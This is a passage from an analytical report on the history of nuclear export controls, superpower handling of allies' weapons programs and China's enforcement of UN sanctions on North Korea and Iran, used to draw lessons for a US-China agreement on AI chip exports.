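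Moscow joined the campaign to require full-scope safeguards. In April 1977 Britain and the Soviet Union proposed a joint text requiring them, and most delegations except the French supported it, according to a summary of British files in Nonproarchive's *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). The State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* reports that in February 1978 the Soviet official Morokhov urged the United States to work with Moscow to get the rule adopted at the next meeting. Soviet officials made the same case to Britain that April.

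Moscow's support stemmed partly from its old quarrel with Bonn. In the February conversation, Morokhov also complained that West Germany was trying to weaken IAEA inspection of Euratom's plants. Full-scope safeguards would probably also have cost Western exporters more than Soviet ones, since most Soviet customers were allies that had already joined the NPT. The records therefore show Moscow supporting a stricter rule that suited its interests, and are weaker evidence of how it would have behaved if the rule had threatened a large Soviet business.

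The two powers also worked together against West Germany's agreement to supply Brazil with enrichment and reprocessing plants, part of a deal that included reactors. In 1977 Gromyko instructed the Soviet ambassador in Bonn to say that Moscow shared the American objections to the plants. The Soviet press did not report this, because Moscow did not want developing countries to see the Soviet Union as America's accomplice in denying them technology. Beijing might likewise find it easier to object privately to a supplier than to make a public agreement with Washington.

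### Fourteen years without a full meeting

After September 1977, the group did not hold another full meeting until March 1991. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had wanted to keep meeting, but France saw no use in it and thought further meetings would anger developing countries. The Carter administration, which was most worried about reprocessing, had meanwhile started a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Nye, then one of its officials, told Stewart that this in effect put off full-scope safeguards indefinitely.

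The break left suppliers without a forum for dealing with new methods of buying. Pakistan was building centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and it bought many of the parts as ordinary industrial goods. One was the inverter, which controls the electricity supply to a motor. Inverters are common in factories, but centrifuges need a type that runs at unusually high frequency. Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking this type, but it did not decide to control exports of it until 1978, by which time Pakistan had working centrifuges.

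Britain then had to approach other countries separately, starting with the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland, followed by six more that might be able to make the devices. It did not approach the Soviet Union. British officials acknowledged Moscow's "generally tough position on non-proliferation questions", but they feared that it would use the information to draw Pakistan away from the West. Washington, too, found it easier to agree on rules with Moscow than to share information about a live case. It hesitated to invite Brazil into the group, partly because it did not want to expose its talks with Brazil to Moscow.

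### The talks that continued

Washington and Moscow kept talking while the suppliers' group was inactive. Potter (2009), an American specialist on nonproliferation, says that the two governments consulted every six months from the mid-1970s to the late 1980s. The talks continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and under both Democratic and Republican presidents. In December 1981, when relations were very poor, a cable to the American embassy in Moscow described nonproliferation as an area of some common interest between the two countries (State Department, *Non-Proliferation Cooperation With the Soviet Union*, 1981).

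In 1983, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and a Soviet missile brought down a South Korean airliner. Anatoly Torkunov, then a diplomat at the Soviet embassy in Washington, recalls in a preface to Orlov and Semenov's book that congressional aides and scholars who met him afterward left their office doors open so that their secretaries could hear the conversation. American and Soviet officials still spent four days in Helsinki in April 1985 preparing for that year's NPT conference. The Los Angeles Times' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Talks End on Successful Note* reported that Richard Kennedy, the chief American delegate, said the aim was to "harmonize if possible" their positions.

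The talks were useful for preparing conferences and keeping pressure on the IAEA to inspect properly, but it is harder to show that they stopped many sales. In a 1982 estimate, American intelligence analysts expected Moscow to exploit proliferation disputes, because Washington had far closer ties with most of the countries concerned and so more to lose.

In his chapter on this period in Orlov and Semenov's book, Aleksandr Kolbin argues that cooperation depended on the two countries having roughly equal means to deal with a problem. That may explain why the talks lasted, since each side could contribute something. But the Soviet Union was a minor exporter when it joined the suppliers' group, so the two did not need to be equals in the market. Moscow's influence over its allies and its position as a sponsor of the NPT were enough to make it a useful partner.

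### What the rules let through

Soviet policy towards India shows how one supplier could undercut another without breaking the guidelines. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India in 1976 because of India's nuclear test. The same year, Moscow agreed to sell India heavy water, which India's Canadian-designed reactors needed. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA safeguards for the sale, and India accepted them in 1977. The sale therefore met the existing rules, but it weakened Canada's penalty and helped a country that refused the full-scope safeguards Moscow was recommending to everyone else.

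The suppliers closed some of these gaps after the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear program. France joined the NPT in 1992, removing the main obstacle to full-scope safeguards. That year the group required them for significant new exports to non-nuclear countries, with exceptions for safety and existing contracts. It also adopted a separate list of dual-use goods, such as the parts Pakistan had bought, and began to circulate notices of refused licences. Under the dual-use guidelines, a government that wants to approve essentially the same sale is supposed to consult the one that refused it.

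There was still nobody to punish a breach. By 1994 members were already complaining about Russian plans to supply enriched uranium and a power reactor to India, which did not have full-scope safeguards.

Common safeguards did not prevent competition for customers either. *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace* finds that Russia and China supplied 19 of the 33 reactors exported since 2000, and the United States only four. Russia offered Belarus $10 billion in credit for a nuclear power station near the Lithuanian border. A customer like Belarus may depend on its supplier for fuel and repairs for forty or fifty years. This record fits Gheorghe's theory that suppliers compete for market share, but they competed over loans and influence as well as looser safeguards.

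### China joins and keeps selling to Pakistan

China joined the Zangger Committee in 1997. The committee required safeguards only on the exported goods, so China could join and still sell reactors to Pakistan, which had never signed the NPT and did not accept full-scope safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group required full-scope safeguards but made an exception for existing contracts. When China joined that group in 2004, it had already built one power reactor at Chashma, in Pakistan, and was committed to a second. Other members accepted that the exception covered the second reactor.

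By 2010 China was planning two more reactors at Chashma. The United States objected that these were new exports and needed the Nuclear Suppliers Group's approval. China maintained that its cooperation with Pakistan was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with its obligations. It built both without an exemption, and then two much larger reactors near Karachi. The group decides by consensus, so China could block any collective finding against itself.

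Washington had weakened its own position in 2008, when it persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from full-scope safeguards. China could reasonably ask why Pakistan should be treated differently. The procedures differed, because the United States sought the other members' consent while China relied on its own reading of an old commitment. But after both sales went ahead, a country with a powerful enough backer could import reactors while keeping some of its nuclear plants closed to inspectors.

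China met the minimum condition, since inspectors have access to the reactors it sold. This suggests that Beijing would follow a clear, limited rule on chips but interpret any vague exception in favour of a close partner.

### What common rules for chips would need

The Zangger Committee could concentrate on equipment with few uses outside the nuclear industry. AI chips are more like inverters, because thousands of harmless companies buy them. A chip list would have to set performance thresholds and count quantities, since many weaker chips can replace a few strong ones. It would also need frequent revision, because chipmakers bring out a new generation every year or two, whereas the Zangger list has had six major amendments in about half a century. If the chip list covered only hardware, it would repeat the omission of 1974 by leaving out rented computing power and trained models.

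The two governments would also need the same test for buyers. As with nuclear exports, they would have to choose between inspecting only the imported goods and inspecting everything. A country might put its new chips in an inspected data centre, move its ordinary work there and use its older chips for a secret military project. Only inspection of all its large data centres would reveal this, and no equivalent of the IAEA exists to do it. The test could be simpler for terrorist groups and countries under UN sanctions: exporters would refuse them, and officials would check who really owned any company buying on their behalf.

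When one government refused a buyer, it would have to tell the other who the buyer was, what goods it wanted and why it was refused, or the buyer could try the second supplier. Washington would be very unlikely to notify Beijing about a company it suspected of buying for China, so the exchange would have to leave out such cases. Britain's silence about Pakistan's inverters suggests that governments would also withhold notices about third countries when these exposed their intelligence or embarrassed a friendly government.

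A rule against undercutting could require a supplier to consult before selling to a buyer that another supplier has refused, as the NSG's does, or it could let the supplier that refused veto the sale. The Western allies used vetoes in CoCom, the Cold War body that coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc, and French officials opposed a similar arrangement for nuclear trade. China would be even less likely to let Washington veto its sales, particularly since Washington refuses some buyers mainly to compete with China. A veto might be acceptable if it covered only buyers that both governments had already agreed to refuse. The dispute over Chashma also suggests that the two governments should list existing contracts at the start, with quantities and end dates, so that neither could later present a new sale as part of an old contract.

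The best time to agree on such rules may be before China has much to sell. Moscow accepted strict nuclear export rules when its exports were small, while France resisted them when it had contracts to protect. If China agreed now, its chip companies would not yet have foreign orders they wanted Beijing to defend.

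## How the superpowers treated the nuclear programs of their own friends

Great powers have usually disliked seeing their friends build the bomb, but how hard they tried to stop it depended on their leverage and on what else they wanted from the friend. China's supply of reactors to Pakistan and the American exemption for India both favoured a partner that the nuclear suppliers' rules were meant to exclude. An agreement to keep AI chips from third parties would face the same pressure for exceptions whenever the buyer was a friend of Washington or Beijing.

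| Patron and friend | What the patron knew | What it did | What it wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and West Germany, 1960s | Bonn might later want a bomb | Kept protecting it and pressed it to join the NPT | Nothing that outweighed denial |
| United States and South Korea, 1970s | Seoul had a secret weapons program | Threatened the relationship | Nothing that outweighed denial |
| United States and Taiwan, 1970s and 1980s | Taiwan was working on plutonium | Made it stop, twice | Nothing that outweighed denial |
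| United States and Israel, 1969 | Israel had a bomb or was close to one | Accepted an undeclared arsenal | A partner in the Middle East |
| United States and Pakistan, 1980s | Pakistan was enriching uranium for a bomb | Waived its own penalties | Help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan |
| Soviet Union and North Korea, 1985 | North Korea was building its own reactor | Made it join the NPT before selling it others | Influence in Pyongyang |
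| Soviet Union and India, 1974 | India had exploded a device | Said nothing critical | A counterweight to China |
| China and Pakistan, early 1980s | Pakistan wanted a bomb | Helped | A counterweight to India |

### Allies that Washington stopped

American troops defended both West Germany and South Korea, so neither country could easily defy the United States. In the mid-1970s, American officials learned that South Korea had a secret nuclear weapons program and was about to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. They warned that buying the plant would endanger the whole relationship, and South Korea cancelled the purchase in early 1976.

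Taiwan's program took longer to stop. Washington made Taiwan give up plutonium work in the late 1970s, but Taiwanese scientists later resumed it in secret. In 1988 one of them, a CIA informant, left for the United States, and Washington had Taiwan shut down the research reactor involved. American intelligence caught the renewed work because it kept watching after Taiwan had promised to stop.

*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) counts all three countries among the successes of American pressure, but argues that such pressure is becoming less effective. A country gives way more readily when no other great power will supply what Washington withholds. In 2014 Vietnam agreed only to a non-binding statement that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell it reactors on easier terms. A government that can choose between American and Chinese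 AI is closer to Vietnam's position than to Taiwan's.

### Israel's undeclared arsenal

On 9 September 1969 CIA director Richard Helms sent President Nixon an envelope that only the president was to open. Its exact contents are still unknown, but the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel crosses the threshold* (2006) says the evidence points to new intelligence on Israel's nuclear program. Later that month Nixon met Israeli prime minister Golda Meir at the White House, and the two reached a private understanding. According to historians' reconstructions, Israel agreed not to test a bomb or announce that it had one, and Washington agreed to stop pressing Israel to join the NPT or admit American inspectors to its reactor at Dimona.

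Rabinowitz explains that the meeting turned Israel's own policy of silence into a lasting secret agreement between the two governments. A review of her book *Bargaining on Nuclear Tests* credits the idea to Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser. The arrangement suited both governments. An open Israeli test would have given Arab governments a stronger reason to seek a bomb or Soviet protection, and it would have forced Washington to choose between punishing a friend and undermining a treaty that was not yet in force.

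### The test site in the Kalahari

South Africa was a more awkward partner. The Carter administration openly opposed apartheid, the country's system of white rule. But American and French companies had supplied South Africa's nuclear industry, so Western governments had some influence over the country, while the Soviet Union had no relations with it.

Around the start of August 1977, a Soviet satellite found a suspected nuclear test site at Vastrap, in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The site had two shafts, each 750 feet deep, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. The National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote privately to President Carter, asking the United States and other governments to make "energetic efforts"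 to prevent a new nuclear state. He sent similar messages to Britain, France and West Germany. On 8 August the Soviet news agency TASS publicly accused South Africa of preparing a nuclear test.

That day Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else. He wrote that South African scientists might be doing weapons research and that a pilot plant at Valindaba could enrich enough uranium for a small weapons program. History News Network suggests that Washington already had similar satellite pictures. If so, Christopher apparently did not know about them or what they showed. On 10 August he sent the White House a draft reply, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), which asked Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout.

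Three days later American officials largely accepted the Soviet claim. In *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, Farley (1977) told Christopher that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, though nobody could say whether a test was imminent. He proposed that the United States and France ask to inspect the site, perhaps with Canada, Britain or the IAEA to make the findings more credible, and that the United States end all nuclear cooperation with South Africa if it refused.

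Farley thought it highly unlikely that South Africa would let inspectors see a real test site. He was willing to let the country dismantle the site without admitting its purpose if it also promised not to test, accepted safeguards on all its nuclear plants and joined the NPT. He wanted American officials to warn Israel not to associate itself with South Africa over the matter. They would also ask Moscow to take no action for a week, because they feared that the UN Security Council might act before their own diplomacy could work.

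*S.A. action eases East-West strain*, an NZPA summary of a New York Times article, reports that Carter wrote to Brezhnev on 15 August that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report. Britain, France and West Germany joined the diplomatic effort. Moscow stayed out of the talks with South Africa, but White House officials said its private approach had improved relations with Washington.

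While Soviet and American diplomats exchanged messages about stopping South Africa from building the bomb, the Soviet state news agency TASS publicly accused Israel, the United States and other NATO countries of helping it do so. The State Department's *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a cable to the embassy in Tokyo, lists three assurances that Washington wanted from South Africa: that it neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari site was not for testing them, and that it would never test one.

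Washington wanted an answer before a UN conference against apartheid opened in Lagos on 22 August, because it expected demands there for much harsher action against South Africa. That day, Christopher told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that South Africa had promised not to develop or test nuclear explosives. Dobrynin called this a first step in the right direction, according to Christopher's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

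In *Information Items*, a memorandum also dated 22 August, national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski (1977) told Carter that American intelligence analysts expected South Africa to continue its weapons program and eventually conduct a test. Brzezinski nevertheless rejected a demand to dismantle the site as "too much to ask". Carter mainly wanted to prevent a test and was willing to let the South Africans lie about their plans. "Let them save face," he wrote, according to *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* (Pierce, 2023).

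Two weeks later, Washington also asked South Africa to commit itself publicly to the NPT and put Valindaba under safeguards. The White House's *South Africa* (1977) records Carter's approval of the request. South Africa did not join the treaty until 1991. In 1978, eight months after the site came to light, American intelligence agencies were "still far from certain" what the country was doing, according to their memorandum *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures*.

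The pressure may have prevented a test, but South Africa still built six nuclear weapons in the 1980s and was working on a seventh when its government decided to destroy them all. Richelson notes in *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* that a 1977 American assessment had correctly predicted that outsiders could only delay the bomb.

In September 1979 an American Vela satellite, designed to spot nuclear tests, detected a flash over the South Atlantic. *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) describes a continuing debate over whether Israel had tested a bomb with South African help. One American intelligence official called the White House's study of the flash a "whitewash" influenced by politics. Washington had a reason not to want proof of a test, because proof would have forced it to respond.

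The Kalahari episode shows that rivals can act together within days when one has information and the other has leverage. But Moscow gave up little by exposing a country with ties to the West. It would have been a harder test if Moscow had reported a suspicious site in a country it valued.

### Pakistan and the war in Afghanistan

Christopher's memorandum of 8 August also reported that France planned to propose changing the design of the plutonium-extraction plant it was selling to Pakistan, so that the plant could produce only reactor fuel. French officials expected Pakistan to protest only mildly, since a strong objection would amount to admitting that it wanted the plutonium. France abandoned the sale in 1978, but Pakistan was already working on centrifuges.

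In April 1979 Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under a law that barred aid to countries importing enrichment equipment without full safeguards. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for arming the resistance. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear program but would "set that aside for the time being". The historian Hal Brands quotes him in the review forum that Maddux introduced.

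In 1981 Congress waived the penalties, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in economic and military aid over six years. The Pressler amendment of 1985 then required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush certified this through 1989. In October 1990 Bush refused, and most American aid stopped. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan twenty months earlier, so Washington had much less to lose by cutting Pakistan off. But evidence of a Pakistani bomb had also grown stronger, so the timing does not prove that the war alone had kept the aid flowing.

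### Failure or damage limitation

Drawing on declassified documents and interviews, Rabinowitz and Miller (2015) find in *Keeping the bombs in the basement* that the United States tried to stop the nuclear programs of Israel, South Africa and Pakistan despite the countries' strategic value. They find that once Washington realised it had failed, it made deals to prevent the three from testing, declaring their capability, turning it into usable weapons or transferring nuclear materials to other countries. They dispute the usual account, in which Washington sacrificed nonproliferation in these cases to keep useful friends.

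On this view the deals were part of nonproliferation policy, because an open test could have embarrassed Washington and provoked other countries to build their own bombs. Brands agrees that American pressure had some effect. He thinks it helped keep South Africa from revealing its capability before the country gave up its weapons, and may have kept nuclear weapons from playing a more open role in Middle Eastern politics.

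Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the forum, accepts that Washington did more than most people thought. But she suspects it would have pushed harder if these countries had been less valuable to it, for example by refusing to sell Israel F-4 fighter jets unless Israel signed the NPT. Leopoldo Nuti goes further and argues that strategic priorities "clearly trumped" nonproliferation. He prefers Rabinowitz's own book to the joint article because it shows how much presidents differed. Carter was reluctant to compromise, whereas Reagan gave keeping partners against the Soviet Union priority over the treaty.

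The deals seem to have limited the damage if the alternative was an openly tested arsenal, but to have failed if more pressure could have prevented an arsenal altogether. Macdonald's example suggests that Washington had leverage over Israel that it chose not to use. The restraint also did not always last, as Pakistan tested in May 1998, within weeks of new Indian tests.

A similar second-best deal for AI would have to require more than silence. An untested bomb is less reliable and less useful for making threats, but a country can secretly use a powerful AI model for hacking or weapons research. The ban on transfers would be more useful than silence. A partner that already had the chips could promise not to resell them, rent them to forbidden customers or publish models trained on them.

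### Moscow's friends

Moscow kept tight control over nuclear programs in Eastern Europe. It supplied reactors and fuel but generally took the used fuel back, so its allies had little material from which to extract plutonium. Its control was weaker where an ally could find another supplier, as Romania did when it bought its power reactors from Canada.

In 1985, Moscow insisted that North Korea join the NPT before receiving the Soviet power reactors it wanted. American officials had reportedly asked Moscow to use its influence. North Korea joined that December but did not sign an inspection agreement until 1992, and the Soviet Union never built the reactors. A smaller reactor that North Korea had built itself at Yongbyon started up in 1986 without inspections and later produced plutonium for its weapons. If Beijing attached conditions to AI chips, it would do better to require inspections before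 the first delivery.

Moscow treated India more gently. The historian Balazs Szalontai, cited by Nuti, found that India's criticism of the NPT in 1967 and 1968 annoyed Moscow mainly because it might encourage West Germany to stay out too. By the time India exploded its device in 1974, West Germany had signed, and a nuclear India might help balance China. Moscow did not criticise the test. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan worsened relations with Pakistan, Moscow was even willing to tolerate an Indian attack on Pakistani nuclear plants.

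Nuti concludes that both superpowers pursued nonproliferation only when nothing more urgent was at stake. That goes slightly too far, because Washington stopped South Korea's program even though South Korea was a front-line Cold War ally. South Korea needed American protection more than Washington needed any particular favour from Seoul, whereas in the 1980s Washington needed the supply route to Afghanistan that Pakistan controlled.

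### China and Pakistan's bomb

China and Pakistan both saw India as an enemy, and in the early 1980s China reportedly gave Pakistan a weapon design and enough highly enriched uranium for about two bombs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's enrichment program, later described this help in writing, but China has denied giving it. China had not yet joined the NPT, so the treaty did not forbid such a transfer.

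Anderson and colleagues use the political scientist Vipin Narang's term "sheltered pursuit" for a country that builds nuclear weapons under a powerful patron's protection. Pakistan had help from two great powers at once, since China assisted its nuclear program while the United States suspended penalties against it.

China still helped Pakistan's nuclear program after joining the NPT in 1992. In the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets for centrifuges. After American protests, Beijing promised in May 1996 not to assist nuclear plants without safeguards. A Chinese bomb design also reached Libya through Khan's smuggling network, and Libya handed it over to American and British officials in 2004. Beijing could not control where Pakistan sent the design, and the weights of an AI model would be just as easy to pass on.

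### Today's likely exceptions

Washington would probably want to deny AI chips to Russia, Iran and North Korea, which all have close ties to Beijing. It would be unlikely to want the same for the Gulf states and Israel, its own most sensitive partners. China would therefore have to cut off more of its friends than the United States would. The NPT was more balanced, because Moscow accepted a ban that also covered its own allies in return for keeping the bomb from West Germany.

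Washington is already supplying its Gulf partners with chips on a large scale. In May 2025 it reached an agreement with the United Arab Emirates for up to 500,000 chips a year. That November, the US Commerce Department authorised G42 in the Emirates and Humain, which the Saudi government backs, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department attached security and reporting conditions, and its November 2026 rule applied to both the Emirates and Israel.

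The risk depends on who runs the data centre. If an American company operates one in Abu Dhabi, it can cut off a customer, much as Washington controlled the warheads it kept in West Germany. If a Gulf company owns and operates the chips, Washington has to rely on promises and inspections, much as it did with Israel's nuclear program.

China has fewer chips to give away, and its help to partners has so far been easier to see in models and research. In February 2025 an executive at Sberbank, a Russian state bank that also develops AI, told Reuters that the bank planned joint research with Chinese scientists. Anyone in Iran or Pakistan can download China's open-weight models, but this is weaker evidence of help than a shipment of chips would be, because American allies can download them too. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has run a DeepSeek model in its own data centre, so the line between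 American and Chinese partners is not clear.

If China had chips to spare, Pakistan would be an obvious customer, since China has already helped its nuclear program. Russia might be the hardest friend for Beijing to refuse, because China values it as a partner against the United States. North Korea depends more on China than Russia does, and UN sanctions in force since 2006 would give Beijing a legal reason to refuse. But Washington did not use its leverage over Israel just because Israel depended on it, and Beijing might not do so with North Korea either.

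A procedure like the one in 1977 would require less of both governments than a joint blacklist. If Washington suspected that a Pakistani company was buying chips for a forbidden military project, it could privately ask Beijing to intervene. Beijing could ask Washington to do the same with a company in the Gulf. Each would have to share enough evidence to be believed, and might have to let the other's friend save face, as Carter did with South Africa. Neither could be sure that an intervention had ended the project in question.

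## How China has enforced UN sanctions on North Korea and Iran

China has already agreed to withhold goods from two of its partners. It voted for every UN sanctions resolution on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, and for the four that imposed sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. Chinese customs officers have applied the North Korean trade bans fairly well at official crossings. Beijing has done much less about the Chinese banks, shipowners and employers that help North Korea earn money. Since 2022 it has opposed new sanctions on North Korea and denied that the old ones on Iran are still in force.

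### The votes on North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Within days the Security Council passed Resolution 1718, which banned selling the country heavy weapons, luxury goods, and items for nuclear and missile programs. By the end of 2017 the Council had adopted nine sanctions resolutions on North Korea, all unanimously, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

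The later resolutions covered much more than weapons. In 2017 the Council banned North Korea from exporting coal, seafood, textiles and most of its other main products. Resolution 2397, adopted that December, barred other countries from selling North Korea industrial machinery, electronics, vehicles and metals. It also capped the country's refined oil imports at 500,000 barrels a year and gave governments two years to send North Korean workers home.

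China voted for all of these sanctions but made sure that North Korea could survive them. In September 2017 the United States proposed a complete oil embargo, but dropped it to get Chinese and Russian votes. In December the Security Council limited crude oil deliveries to 4 million barrels a year. The Diplomat (2017) cites a Reuters estimate that China was already sending about 3.8 million barrels a year through a pipeline, so the limit required no cut. The deliveries China later reported to the UN were about the same as in earlier years, according to NK News' *China’s crude oil exports to North Korea*.

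### What customs officers stopped

In mid-2017 Chinese officials began holding up trade with North Korea for inspections, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. By December, Chinese imports from North Korea were 82 per cent lower than a year earlier and exports 23 per cent lower, according to Panjiva's *China Tightens North Korea Sanctions, $1.6 billion Surplus Financing A Question*. Customs figures relayed by Chinascope show that total trade fell 57.8 per cent in the first eight months of 2018, to $1.51 billion.

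Some banned goods still got through. NK News' *China continued sanctioned commodities trade with N. Korea in December* found goods from newly banned categories in the customs data for December 2017. This is weak evidence of cheating, because the Security Council adopted Resolution 2397 on 22 December, and China told the United Nations (2018) that its ban on the imports took full effect on 23 January. NK News' *Implementation of sectoral sanctions appears stronger in 2018* reported that compliance seemed better than in 2017, although machinery and vehicles continued to cross the border.

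The ban on luxury goods achieved much less. Resolution 1718 left each government to decide what counted as a luxury, and Beijing followed this vague rule less closely than the clear one, as with the Chashma reactors. Chinascope cites an estimate that luxuries made up 17.8 per cent of what North Korea bought from China in 2017. More than half of that was expensive televisions and other electronics.

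Trade between China and North Korea has since recovered. It was worth $2.79 billion in 2019, collapsed when North Korea closed its border during the pandemic, and reached $2.73 billion in 2025, according to StratNews Global. The South China Morning Post reported that the total for April 2026 was the highest for any month since December 2017. But much of this trade is legal. For example, wigs are among North Korea's main exports to China, and no resolution bans them.

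North Korea's exports are a better test, since the 2017 resolutions were meant to cut them. Goods exports fell from $1.77 billion in 2017 to $469 million in 2025, according to South Korean trade figures in The Korea Times (2026). China accounted for 98 per cent of North Korea's trade in 2025, so a fall of nearly three-quarters suggests that Chinese customs officers still enforce most of the bans. The trade figures leave out smuggling. *China-North Korea Trade* (2020), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, assumes that officials stop banned goods in formal channels while smugglers avoid those channels.

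### Oil and coal at sea

Much of the smuggling happened at sea. The Council had created a Panel of Experts in 2009 to investigate breaches. Taipei Times (2020) describes a report in which the Panel accused a Chinese-flagged tanker, the Yun Hong 8, of calling at the North Korean port of Nampo at least ten times in 2019 to deliver refined petroleum. The report also included a photograph of North Korean coal ships anchored near the Chinese port of Lianyungang, where, the Panel said, crews transferred coal from ship to ship. Beijing complained of a "serious lack of accuracy" in the information about the tanker.

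The UN Panel of Experts reported that illicit deliveries of refined oil to North Korea had exceeded the annual limit several times over by the end of September 2020 (United Nations, 2021). Coal shipments largely stopped that July, during the pandemic, but the Panel's 2023 report found that ship-to-ship coal exports were continuing (United Nations, 2023). By September 2023 North Korea had probably exceeded the oil limit for the sixth year in a row, by a factor of two or three, according to 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024). Fifty-five governments called for action, but Russia and China blocked it.

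Tankers of several nationalities took part in the deliveries, and some transferred their cargo in North Korean waters, so China was not responsible for every delivery. The coal ships are stronger evidence that Beijing tolerated smuggling, because a loaded ship waiting off a major Chinese port is within easy reach of the Chinese coastguard.

### From votes to vetoes

Resolution 2397 committed the Security Council to restrict oil further if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. After North Korea did so in 2022, the United States proposed lowering the annual limits to 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 barrels of refined oil. China and Russia vetoed the proposal on 26 May, while the other 13 members supported it. China argued that more sanctions would only make the situation worse. But China had already agreed to some further restriction when it voted for Resolution 2397,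 and it could have proposed a smaller cut.

The Quincy Institute dates the change in Chinese policy to 2018, when Beijing began calling for sanctions relief. In December 2019, days before the deadline for sending North Korean workers home, China and Russia proposed lifting that requirement along with the bans on textiles and seafood.

The Panel of Experts needed a new mandate every year, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. China abstained, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. The abstention is weak evidence of what Beijing wanted, because Russia's veto was enough to end the Panel. The sanctions have no expiry date, so they stayed in force.

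In October 2024, eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team outside the UN to replace the Panel. China and Russia are not members, and much of the team's information comes from member governments, so Beijing can more easily dismiss its findings as partisan. Its members would prefer to have the Panel back, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*. In the meantime, they have responded to some of the activity with their own sanctions. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports new American, Australian and EU measures over North Korea's hacking and its workers abroad.

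### Workers, hackers and banks

China told the UN in 2018 that work permits for North Koreans could not run beyond 22 December 2019, but between 20,000 and 70,000 North Koreans still work in China, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). The delay in sending workers home was partly due to the pandemic, since North Korea closed its border a month after the deadline. Between 10,000 and 20,000 workers went home from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new workers arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, and the team expects more.

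North Korea also keeps 1,000 to 1,500 computer specialists in China, far more than in any other country, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025). They work remotely for foreign companies under false identities and send their pay to the North Korean government. The US Treasury has named one company with teams in Shenyang and Dandong whose workers used Chinese citizens as fronts for their banking. North Korean hackers rely on Chinese currency traders to turn stolen cryptocurrency into cash.

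The monitoring team found that North Korea had laundered money through at least fifteen Chinese banks. It did not accuse particular companies, and a bank may not know who controls an account. The Chinese government has less excuse, because members of the team had given it most of the information about China, including names, in 2024. War on the Rocks' *Walls and Ladders* similarly complained that the same people kept appearing in the UN Panel's earlier cases because China and Russia did not act against them.

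These earnings help North Korea pay for its legal trade. In 2025 it imported $2.19 billion more in goods than it exported. The monitoring team estimates that workers abroad earned the government $450 million to $800 million that year and that hackers stole at least $1.65 billion in cryptocurrency by September. Together these could have covered the whole deficit if North Korea had converted all the stolen cryptocurrency into money. Lax policing of banks and employers therefore lets North Korea make up much of the income it loses when Chinese customs officers enforce the ban on coal.

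Beijing has sometimes acted against individual companies. In September 2016, Chinese police investigated Dandong Hongxiang, a trading company on the North Korean border, after American prosecutors raised the case with Beijing. The prosecutors then charged the company and its owner with helping a sanctioned North Korean bank. The investigation showed that Chinese police could pursue a well-connected trader, but they did so only under American pressure.

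### Iran before the snapback

The four resolutions of 2006–2010 restricted Iran's trade in arms and in goods for its nuclear and missile programs. They did not ban purchases of Iranian oil, which mattered a great deal to China. Beijing bargained to soften each text and then voted for it.

China was also one of the six powers that negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. China and the United States took joint responsibility for redesigning Iran's unfinished reactor at Arak to produce much less plutonium. Britain replaced the United States on the project after President Trump left the deal in 2018. China's work at Arak went further than withholding goods, because its engineers were helping to make a friendly country's nuclear program less dangerous.

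Beijing was less helpful with Chinese companies that supplied Iran. American prosecutors charged the businessman Li Fangwei in 2014 with using front companies to evade sanctions, and accused him of being a major supplier of Iran's missile program. He has never stood trial in the United States.

Washington had more success against ZTE, a large Chinese telecoms company that pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally shipping American equipment to Iran. When ZTE broke the terms of its settlement, the US Commerce Department cut off its supply of American components in April 2018, and within weeks the company stopped most of its operations. Trump lifted the ban after Xi Jinping appealed to him, in return for another large fine and outside supervision. ZTE had broken American export law, so its case is better evidence of American leverage than of Beijing's willingness to enforce UN rules.

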